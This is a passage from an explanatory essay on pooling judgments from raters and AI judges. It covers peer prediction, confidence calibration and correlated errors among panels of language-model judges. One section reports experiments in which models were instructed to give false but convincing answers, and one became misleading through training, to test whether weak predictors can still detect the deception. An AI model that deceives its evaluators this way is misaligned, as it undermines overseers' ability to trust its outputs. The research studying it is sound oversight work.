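They suggest a simple way to apply the idea, by giving some raters only 15 seconds per item. An organiser could also use this to check a pool. If slower raters agree no more often than chance on items that the quick raters judged alike, the pool shows no sign of knowledge gained from the extra time. If they agree more often than that, they share something the quick raters lack, which may be knowledge or a misconception that takes longer than 15 seconds to apply.

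### When raters know more than they can report

Most of this theory assumes that a rater's private impression falls into the same few categories as the permitted answers. But a grader who can only answer "pass" or "fail" has a more detailed impression than that. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this mismatch can change what the answers mean.

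In the main example, each rater's impression of an essay is its true quality plus an error. The average essay has a quality of 0, and errors are typically about as large as the essays' distances from that average. The organiser tells raters to pass an essay if their impression is above 0.1 and pays them for agreeing with each other. A rater whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay under that rule, but should expect the other rater's impression to be closer to 0. The other rater has only a 48% chance of passing it, so the first rater earns more on average by answering "fail".

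As raters near the line start to fail essays, the line moves up, and raters just above the new line face the same choice, until everyone fails every essay. An announced line of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but even the smallest deviation from it starts the same drift.

The same-item-minus-different-item score prevents this collapse, because raters who all give every essay the same grade score zero, but it shifts the standard they apply. Suppose the organiser wants raters to pass only the best quarter of essays. A rater who thinks an essay falls just below that standard expects another rater to pass it with a probability of about 35%. That is above the usual 25%, so "pass" scores higher than "fail". Raters therefore lower their threshold until they pass half of all essays. Their reports still contain information about quality, but "pass" now means "above average", whatever standard the organiser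 announced.

Frongillo and colleagues found similar limits in two other schemes. Their remedy is to ask raters for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and convert it to pass or fail afterwards. In their model, this gives the organiser a larger choice of stable standards. The remedy doesn't address irrelevant shared signals, which they set aside.

### Experiments with people

We can't tell from theory which equilibrium real people will choose. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues reported an online experiment in which nearly 2,000 people played 861 games. The players imagined that they were children collecting sweets from a house. One kind of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time, the other kind did so 70% of the time, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one sweet and reported to a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players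 according to how their reports compared. The researchers made it clear that players could claim to have either sweet.

In the first version, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. They could expect 91 cents a round if they were honest and $1.50 if all three always said "M&M's". All three were saying it in 8% of games at the start and about 46% at the end, when everyone was honest in only about 5%. A clown with no other information would have seen near-perfect agreement in many of these games and learned nothing about the houses.

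The researchers then paid $1.50 for agreement on either sweet, to make it harder for players to settle on one. In 36% of games, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some later said they had chosen gummy bears for that reason.

Two further payment rules, for groups of four, removed the advantage of unanimity. Under one, a player could earn more by breaking from a unanimous answer. The other paid only 15 cents for unanimity, against an average of 50 cents for honesty. Few groups then settled on a single answer, but no game under either rule ended with everyone answering honestly. Many players seemed to answer more or less at random.

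Honesty was most common without peer prediction, when people played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. Telling the truth took no effort because they could see the sweet, whereas rating an essay honestly takes time because the rater has to read it. Gao, Mao and colleagues therefore suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks on which honest work is much harder than strategic behaviour. Players could also see the payment table and their group's past reports, which probably made coordination easier than it would be among strangers who each rate a few items.

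Other experiments have been more encouraging. John and colleagues asked psychologists about questionable research practices, and more admitted to them when the Bayesian Truth Serum determined the rewards. In a 2021 trial that Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. People rewarded for matching the predictions of a separate team of exceptionally good forecasters were more accurate than those who had no reward for accuracy. The researchers scored that team against real outcomes. The trial therefore shows that people make more effort when they expect a comparison with experts, which is closer to checking against trusted evaluators than to scoring a pool against itself.

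### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI models. They want to evaluate strong models without an even stronger judge. A capable model may be able to deceive a weaker one that grades it, so their method gives the weaker model a task other than grading.

Several models, called participants, answer the same question in writing. A further model, which may be much smaller, then acts as a predictor. (The paper calls it an expert, though it may know very little.) For each pair of participants, the method takes these steps:

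1. It shows the predictor a few earlier questions with the second participant's answers, followed by the new question, and measures the probability that the predictor gives to the second participant's actual answer.
2. It repeats the measurement after also showing the predictor the first participant's answers to the same questions.
3. It credits the first participant with the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

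The first participant's score is therefore

S₁ = Σ [ln P(A₂ | A₁) − ln P(A₂)]

where *A₁* and *A₂* are the two answers, and the sum covers the other participants and all the predictors. If seeing the first answer triples the probability of the second, the first participant gains about 1.1 points. If it halves the probability, the participant loses about 0.7. The comparison works on whole answers of several hundred words, including the reasoning, so it doesn't need multiple-choice questions.

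The idea is that a well-informed answer should help the predictor foresee even other participants' mistakes. Kong and Schoenebeck similarly assume that experts know what less expert people believe.

#### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes all participants and predictors share a *prior*, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

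An honest answer here is whatever the participant privately believes, which may be wrong. Other equilibria can give participants the same reward. If every participant swapped "true" and "false", for example, each answer would predict the others as well as before. The theorem also assumes that each participant has a single private answer to report, so it doesn't cover the case that concerned Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, in which raters can report either what they know or an irrelevant signal they share.

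The second theorem lets priors differ, provided that they come from one population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately the best policy if there are enough participants and enough predictors. The number of each must be at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

*I₀* limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, *L₀* limits how far priors can differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most a participant could gain by lying, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For yes/no questions with *I₀* + *L₀* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,900 participants and as many predictors. A larger ε would reduce the number, but two independent participants who are each right 80% of the time gain only about 0.07 from each other per question, so ε = 0.1 would guarantee very little. The experiments suggest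 that smaller pools may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

#### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In one test, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and a predictor with 7 billion parameters scored their answers. The larger versions generally scored higher.

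In the tests of deception, participants were copies of the same model, some instructed to answer helpfully and others to give false but convincing answers. The researchers compared peer prediction with the ordinary approach, in which an AI judge reads each answer and grades it from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades were worse than random at identifying honest answers. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and it tended to work better as the size gap widened.

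Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. Testimony, whether honest or misleading, has a larger effect on a juror who must rely on the witness than on one who can work out the answer alone. They found a similar pattern with participants from different model families, and with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

The method often failed on individual questions. In tests with an honest and a deceptive copy of one model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. A predictor with 360 million parameters favoured the honest copy 80% of the time when the participants had 3 billion. But a predictor with 3 billion did so only 44% of the time when the participants had 7 billion, which is worse than chance. The highest figure came from a predictor larger than the participants, so size alone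 doesn't determine the result.

The theory doesn't explain how the method can tell participants apart when there are only two. With an ideal predictor, both would get the same score on every question, because by Bayes' rule the first answer raises the probability of the second by the same factor as the second raises the probability of the first. Any difference in their scores must come from the predictor's limitations, which may be part of why the choice of predictor matters so much.

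#### From honesty to correctness

An organiser usually wants right answers as well as honest ones. Qiu and colleagues measured how the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct:

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
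| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Small predictors beat small judges, but the largest predictor tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. The best judge did somewhat better than the best predictor. All the correlations are low, partly because each is between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome.

Averages over whole subjects gave a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.50 between score and accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where choosing the highest-scoring models would have tended to select less accurate ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the results may vary by subject because models' priors differ less in science and mathematics.

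The scores also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were inconsistent when three were.

#### Using the scores as a training signal

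The researchers also tested whether the scores could restore a model's accuracy. They first made an 8-billion-parameter model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. Although the predictor had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the grades of an AI judge with either 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

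The training answers came from four copies of the original model, only one of which was instructed to deceive. The pool therefore contained many honest answers from a model that knew much of the material, and the training restored accuracy that the model had recently lost. This result is good evidence that a very weak model can help recover knowledge that a pool already has. The experiment doesn't test whether the method helps a pool without that knowledge.

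### If every model lacks the answer

Suppose none of the participants knows the answer to a yes/no question, and the predictor is familiar with their habits. If they guess independently, one answer doesn't help predict another, and the scores average zero. An organiser who looks at the scores, and not just the ranking, could notice this after enough questions.

Models that learned from similar text are more likely to share a misconception. Suppose two of them always make the same mistake, and the predictor can't predict which answer it leads to. Seeing one model's answer then raises the probability the predictor assigns to the other's from 50% to nearly 100%. As in the length example, but with a logarithm in the formula, each model scores about 0.69 points per question, ten times as much as each of two independent models that are right 80% of the time.

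The result is different if the predictor can predict the mistake from the question alone. It then gives the wrong answer a high probability before seeing another model's answer, and seeing that model repeat the mistake barely raises it. Like Kong and Schoenebeck's 15-second raters, the predictor in effect removes credit for whatever a weak model would predict. Mistakes still earn high scores when strong models share them and weak ones don't predict them. On difficult questions, these are the hardest mistakes for an organiser to catch by other means.

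Scores near zero are ambiguous too. The models may be guessing, or they may all be giving an answer so obvious that the predictor expected it. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. An organiser can use the same tasks to check whether the highest-scoring models are right. The organiser should check each subject separately, because a predictor that works in mathematics may reward the wrong models in general knowledge.

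## Asking raters whether they know

An organiser can also ask raters how sure they are, or let them answer "I don't know". This takes little effort, and it helps a lot if the replies are accurate. Suppose three members of a pool of eleven are each right 90% of the time on two-option questions, while the other eight guess. If everyone votes independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If the eight guessers abstain, this rises to about 97%.

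### Calibration and discrimination

Raters are *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 70% of the answers they call 70% certain are correct. They *discriminate* if they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Raters can be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones even when their overall confidence doesn't match their accuracy, and vice versa. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, imagines someone who gets 60% of questions right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 89% in every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. If someone is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, the ratings are accurate on average but don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

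To recognise an uninformed pool, an organiser needs confidence ratings with both calibration and discrimination. If the ratings aren't calibrated, a rating of 89% could come from a rater who is always wrong at that level, so the organiser can't tell what level of confidence indicates knowledge rather than guessing. Ranking the answers by confidence doesn't solve this, because even guessers are surer of some answers than of others. The organiser also needs discrimination to separate the questions the pool can answer from those it can't. The organiser can't determine either property from the ratings alone, and so has to measure both on test questions.

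### Confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, studied what happens when an organiser takes the more confident rater's answer. Students answered two-option questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired students of similar accuracy, who never met, and picked the more confident partner's answer to each question. He had adjusted the ratings beforehand so that people who are always confident would not be picked every time.

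In the first study, 38 students judged which of two briefly flashed displays contained a patch with a different contrast. In the second, 60 students compared the areas and populations of randomly paired European countries. The more confident answers beat those of the better partner in both studies. Koriat then turned to questions that included many on which most people choose the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

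| Task | Better partner | More confident answers | Less confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Areas of countries | 78.4 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
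| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident answers were the least accurate. For the lines and shapes together, they were right 20% of the time, compared with 25% for the weaker partner and 32% for the less confident answers. The drop on general knowledge was small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the less confident answer would have helped on the misleading questions and hurt on all the others, and an organiser without the answers can't tell which questions are misleading.

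Koriat's explanation is that people consider several cues, choose the answer that most of them favour, and feel surer the more the cues agree. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, set out the model. If a share *s* of the cues favours the chosen answer, confidence is

C = 1 − √(s(1 − s))

Suppose each rater considers five cues, drawn independently from a shared stock. On one question, 70% of the shared cues point to the right answer, and on another, 30% do.

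| Split among the five cues | Confidence | Share of raters | Right when 70% of cues favour the truth | Right when 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 17% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.60 | 39% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.51 | 44% | 70% | 30% |
| All raters | | 100% | 84% | 16% |

The confidence ratings have the same distribution on both questions, so an organiser can't use them to tell a question that 84% of raters get right from one that 84% get wrong.

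In 2018, Koriat combined results from 16 experiments, 11 of them from his own laboratory. The experiments covered subjects including geography, memory for words and sentences, and guesses about other people's preferences. In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on ordinary questions, but the pattern reversed on misleading questions.

The British Psychological Society reported that, after the 2012 results appeared, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether anything could reveal in advance which problems mislead a crowd. Asking the raters is little help. In one experiment in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items* (Koriat, 2017), 18 students knew that exactly half of the line and shape pairs misled most people. They flagged 51% of the misleading pairs and 49% of the others. On geography questions, 50 students did no better. Another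 23 students, who saw the right answers first, flagged 61% of the misleading questions and 42% of the rest.

People may do better on trick problems, where careful thought can correct the first answer that comes to mind. One of Koriat's problems asks how long a frog takes to leave a thirty-metre well if it climbs two metres each day and slips back one each night. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 29. On specialist questions, careful thought usually can't correct a wrong first answer. When raters' confidence can't be used to detect a mistaken majority, their predictions of others' answers sometimes can, as in the Philadelphia example.

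### Where confidence helps

Confidence is useful in the many fields where misleading questions are rare. Koriat points out that it is easy to write general-knowledge questions that people get right half the time, but hard to collect many that they get right less often. Accuracy also depends on how researchers choose the questions. In one experiment he cites, people got 53% right on questions picked informally and 72% right on a representative sample.

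Litvinova and colleagues examined the diagnoses of 102 radiologists reading mammograms and 13 specialists reading X-rays of the lower spine. The doctors had judged the same images twice, months apart. Doctors were most confident on the images where their colleagues agreed with them, whether or not the majority was right. When a doctor gave two conflicting diagnoses of the same image, the more confident one was right more often than a random choice between them. Hasan and Trueblood (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making*, found that choosing the more confident answer also helped novices and medical professionals who were looking for cancer in images of cells.

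On images where most doctors were wrong, the rule didn't do clearly worse than keeping the first diagnosis, which is better than the model predicts. But all the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so that part of the study tested for false alarms but not for missed tumours. Litvinova and colleagues recommend the more confident diagnosis unless one suspects that the experts do worse than chance, as an organiser checking for an uninformed pool may.

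Confidence was less useful in general practice. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups from the diagnoses of 260 doctors who had read written cases and 30 who had seen actors playing patients. More confident doctors were somewhat more accurate on the written cases, but confidence had no detectable relationship with accuracy when the patients were actors. In both settings, the group's most common diagnosis worked better than the most confident doctor's. Choosing the most experienced doctor tended to make results worse.

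Confidence helps when the cues that raters share point to the right answer on most questions. It helps more when the raters' abilities are not too different and their judgments are fairly independent. A study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, found that relying on the best doctor works better than combining opinions if doctors' abilities differ too much. In Koriat's 2012 study, on questions about lines and shapes that most people got right, the more confident of two people's answers was correct 6.6 percentage points more often than the less confident one. When both answers came from the same person a week apart, the difference was only 2.7 points.

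### Wording and payment

Instructions can hide raters' ignorance. Koriat's students rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, and for several tasks Koriat told them that 50% meant chance but that they should try to use the full range. A guesser who follows this advice will report high confidence in some guesses. One student in the first study chose 50% every time, and Koriat removed her and her partner from the analysis. Removing them makes sense in a study of differences in confidence, but an organiser looking for ignorance would want to keep her replies.

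An "I don't know" option also needs a clear meaning. If the only alternative to choosing a winner is "tie", raters who think two answers are equally good will give the same reply as raters who can't judge either one. Separate options for "I don't have the training" and "I would need to see more" would also help.

Payment determines how sure a rater has to be before answering. Suppose a right answer earns *R* points, a wrong one costs *L*, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A rater who wants the most points should answer only if the probability of being right is above

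L / (R + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, raters should answer only when they are more than 75% sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves a rater's expected score, so uninformed raters have no reason to abstain. But paying for "I don't know" lets competent raters earn money without doing the work.

Payment can't make raters aware of a mistake they don't suspect. In an earlier experiment that Koriat describes, people bet money on their answers. They bet more on right answers when most people got the question right, but they bet heavily on wrong answers to misleading questions and lost money.

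### An AI judge that abstains

Companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of a web page by showing each to some of their visitors. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether an AI judge could predict the winner from screenshots. The work comes from Squoosh, a company whose product makes such predictions.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16 to 20 times on each of 330 past tests. Its majority choices agreed with the recorded winners at a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement). But 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. On the tests with significant results, kappa was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero.

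Dooskin then had the judge abstain unless at least 80% of its votes went to one page. This serves the same purpose as asking for confidence, and it resembles the vote among cues in Koriat's model. The judge abstained on 51% of the tests. On the remaining significant tests, kappa rose to 0.31, which would correspond to about 66% accuracy if each version won half the time. The margin of error was wide, from 0.03 to 0.56, and Dooskin had tried several thresholds. Requiring a unanimous vote should have left the best predictions, but kappa was only 0.17.

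A follow-up used 109 other tests and a rule fixed in advance. The judge voted unanimously on 33 of them and was right on 25, or 76%. But the new version of the page had won 31 of those 33 tests, so always choosing it would have been right 94% of the time. Kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. The sample is too small to rule out that abstention works, but the result doesn't support the paper's title. The judge was consistent, though, since its unanimous choices matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests that could be compared.

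The votes also contained much less information than their number suggests. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same test, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three versions of the judge, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.51, so 16 votes were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones. High correlation alone doesn't show that the judge was ignorant, because votes that are always right would also be identical. But here the votes mostly agreed on something other than the outcome. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a kappa of 0.74, while each agreed with the recorded winners at only about 0.2. If the two models had shared only knowledge of the winners, their kappa with each other would have been about 0.04.

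People who run A/B tests for a living did no better. Fifteen of them judged 50 pairs of pages, in which the old version had won half the time and the new version the other half. Only 48.5% of their answers were right, and their majority was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Even their high-confidence answers were right only 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, and their 15 votes were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Dooskin attributes this to shared professional beliefs about what makes a page sell. If so, the experts were an uninformed pool with a shared cue, and this could not be seen from their confidence.

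### How well models recognise their own mistakes

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, measured how well several signals separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The signals included the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave its answer, and its internal activity. The measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

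Across six families of models, the best signal reached an AUROC of between 0.64 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong answer had the higher score 11% to 36% of the time. AUROC measures only discrimination, or how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so Koriat's imaginary rater, who reports 90% when right and 89% when wrong, would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

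Five of the six families scored lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, than on school science questions. For one 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.68. One would expect this if models' confidence, like people's, partly follows popular belief, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help much. In one test, AUROC was 0.53 with 6 samples per question and 0.57 with 24. The models' written reasons for changing an answer gave no usable sign of whether the original answer had been right. Hu tested older open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may recognise their mistakes better. The figures are also lower bounds, because a better method might get more information from the same signals.

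Hu was mainly interested in models that see one another's answers and can then change their own. A system that blocked only the harmful changes would have to identify which original answers were right, so it runs into the same limit. On TruthfulQA questions, groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that started mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Hu estimated that preventing this collapse would require an AUROC of about 0.96. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports a similar pattern in human pairs. Discussion made answers more accurate where most people were right and less accurate where most were wrong. An organiser should therefore collect confidence ratings before raters talk to one another.

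### What silence and confidence are worth as evidence

If raters normally answer when they know, a whole pool choosing "I don't know" can be strong evidence that nobody in it knows. Suppose test questions show that raters choose "I don't know" 5% of the time when they know the answer and 60% of the time when they don't. If all eleven members of a pool independently choose it, that result is 12 times as likely if nobody knows the answer as if exactly one member does, and 144 times as likely as if two do. The organiser should look at individual replies because a lone expert hardly changes the average. For example, ten ratings of 50% and one of 100% average about 55%.

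Raters who report low confidence may still know a little. In an early experiment that Koriat recounts, people matched words from unfamiliar languages with their translations and did better than chance, although they seemed to be guessing. A vote among many such raters can be useful, even when each of them would rather have abstained. Before concluding from abstentions that no rater knows anything, an organiser can ask raters for their best guess on some test questions and see whether those guesses beat chance.

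High confidence is weaker evidence because a shared misconception can produce it almost as easily as knowledge can. Suppose raters are confident 90% of the time when they know the answer and 80% of the time when they share a misconception about it. All eleven raters are then less than four times as likely to be confident when they know the answer as when they share the misconception. The organiser can estimate the 80% figure by including test questions that often mislead people in the field, but only for misconceptions that someone has already discovered.

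## Panels of AI judges

An AI judge costs little to run, so an organiser who doubts one judge can add eight more. Developers often pick models from different companies, hoping that different training will lead to different mistakes. In practice, the judges share so many mistakes that nine of them can be worth about two independent votes.

### The effective number of votes

Score a judge 1 for each item it gets wrong and 0 for each item it gets right. Suppose the scores of all *k* judges have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, φ. From the earlier formula for the error of an average, the variance of the panel's average can then be written as:

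σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k

If *n* judges erred independently, their average would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes, the formula applied earlier to the votes on web pages:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five such judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 1/0.391, or 2.56.

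The correlation between two judges' errors is

φ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where *e₁* and *e₂* are their error rates and *e₁₂* is the share of items that both get wrong. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, independence would make both wrong on 9%. A correlation of 0.391 means that both are wrong on about 17%.

To calculate φ, an organiser needs the right answers to some items. Even then, the effective number measures the judges' independence, not their knowledge. Nine judges who flip coins count as nine votes under this formula, even though their votes carry no information, so the number means little without the judges' accuracy.

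### Nine judges, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

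The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one, Qwen3-32B. Using the vote was therefore better than picking a judge at random, but almost no better than using the best judge.

Kohli simulated how accurate a panel of independent judges would have been. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers had disagreed, then estimated how often each judge gave each label in each group, depending on which label was right. He used those frequencies to draw each judge's vote separately. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

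All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would have expected all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. The judges were right 91% of the time when they were unanimous and 63% when they were not. Unanimity was therefore informative, but the 9% error rate for unanimous verdicts was hundreds of times higher than independent votes would have produced.

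Some of the overlap in the judges' errors could arise without any shared misconception, because some items are harder than others. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, but an item that is easy for people can still be hard for all nine judges.

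The other obvious explanations also had little support. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or making the answers more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Pairs from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.

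Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of 1,000 items. One used the same task with different sentences. In another, the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in the third, they chose the better of two AI answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Best judge | Panel | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
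| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better AI answer | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

### Whether better weights would help

Kohli also tried to close the gap by counting the votes differently. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which needs no answer key, made the panel slightly worse on the main set and closed 11% of the gap on the explanations. Weighting judges by their accuracy on known answers closed about 1% of the gap on the main set and did not measurably narrow it on the others. A third method used known answers to give less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. It closed 21% of the gap on the AI answers but did worse than a plain majority vote on the explanations. Kohli left it out of his headline figure of 11% because it was unstable.

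Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes, but his own table suggests that this is too strong. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on the last three tasks it would have closed between 33% and 46% of the gap. Kohli identified the best judge on the same items, which inflates these figures, but the effect should be small with nine judges and 1,000 items. An organiser with enough test questions to rank the judges may do better to use the best one than to let all nine vote.

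### What counts as an error

The right answer in these experiments is the most common human label. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", that label had less than half of the votes. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these items are ambiguous sentences on which people were almost evenly split, and the models chose the slightly less popular reading. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

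An answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions that 37 models had answered. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and for six of these the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous errors are worth checking by hand before counting them against the judges. Such agreement was rare even among the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and the key was usually valid for those.

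Kohli compared the models with people by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people, because the answer key came from the same 100 labellers. If 90 of them shared a misconception, the key would treat it as correct and their mistake would not be counted. The comparison therefore shows that the models' deviations from majority opinion overlap more than people's do, but it doesn't establish that people are more independent judges of what is true.

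### Polling models when nobody can check

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any way of counting votes could make models more truthful without outside checks. They asked each of five open models (Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B) every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question. All the questions had two possible answers. There were 100 on reading comprehension, 100 on common sense, 100 on events after the models' training and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

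The researchers compared five rules:

- choosing the majority's answer
- choosing the most confident answer
- weighting votes by stated confidence
- weighting votes by how popular each model expected its answer to be
- choosing the surprisingly popular answer, the one with more votes than the models predicted

No rule consistently beat a single answer. On reading comprehension, for example, a single answer from GPT-oss-120B was right 80% of the time on average, and the five rules applied to its 25 answers scored between 80% and 84%. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, but it rules out the large gains that independent errors would bring.

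On the forecasting questions, every rule scored close to 50%, and so did single answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call these questions the clearest test, since a method that can extract hidden expertise should succeed there, but the pool may have had no expertise to extract. The result is better read as showing that 125 votes from an uninformed pool are no more accurate than one.

The common-sense results need more caution. For three of the four models tested, the majority of 25 answers was 23 or 24 percentage points less accurate than a single answer. This can happen if a model slightly favors a wrong answer on many questions. However, the most common answer rarely changed when the researchers made the models' answers more random, which suggests that few votes were close. A scoring error could also explain the three nearly identical drops.

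The most striking figure comes from the 35 expert questions, where choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. It says more about the questions than about the method. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could answer, and on a yes/no question a model that isn't right must be wrong. Single answers from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so reversing almost any rule would have scored well. (The paper's appendix claims large gains for the surprisingly popular method on these questions, but its tables show the method right on only 8% to 29% of them.)

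An organiser couldn't have used the reversal anyway, because the reversed rule did about as well as guessing on the other three sets, and an organiser can't tell from the votes which kind of set they have. The method depends on a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted, and there was little sign of one among these models. They were good at predicting how other models would vote, but their confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right.

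*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of the study, suggests treating agreement as a possible warning that a question needs more checking. That would waste effort on Kohli's items, where the unanimous answers were the most accurate. It makes more sense for questions that an organiser already has reason to think are misleading.

### Questions with no answer

Models might agree because they know the same things, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave them questions with no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to the models and told them to choose A, B, C or D.

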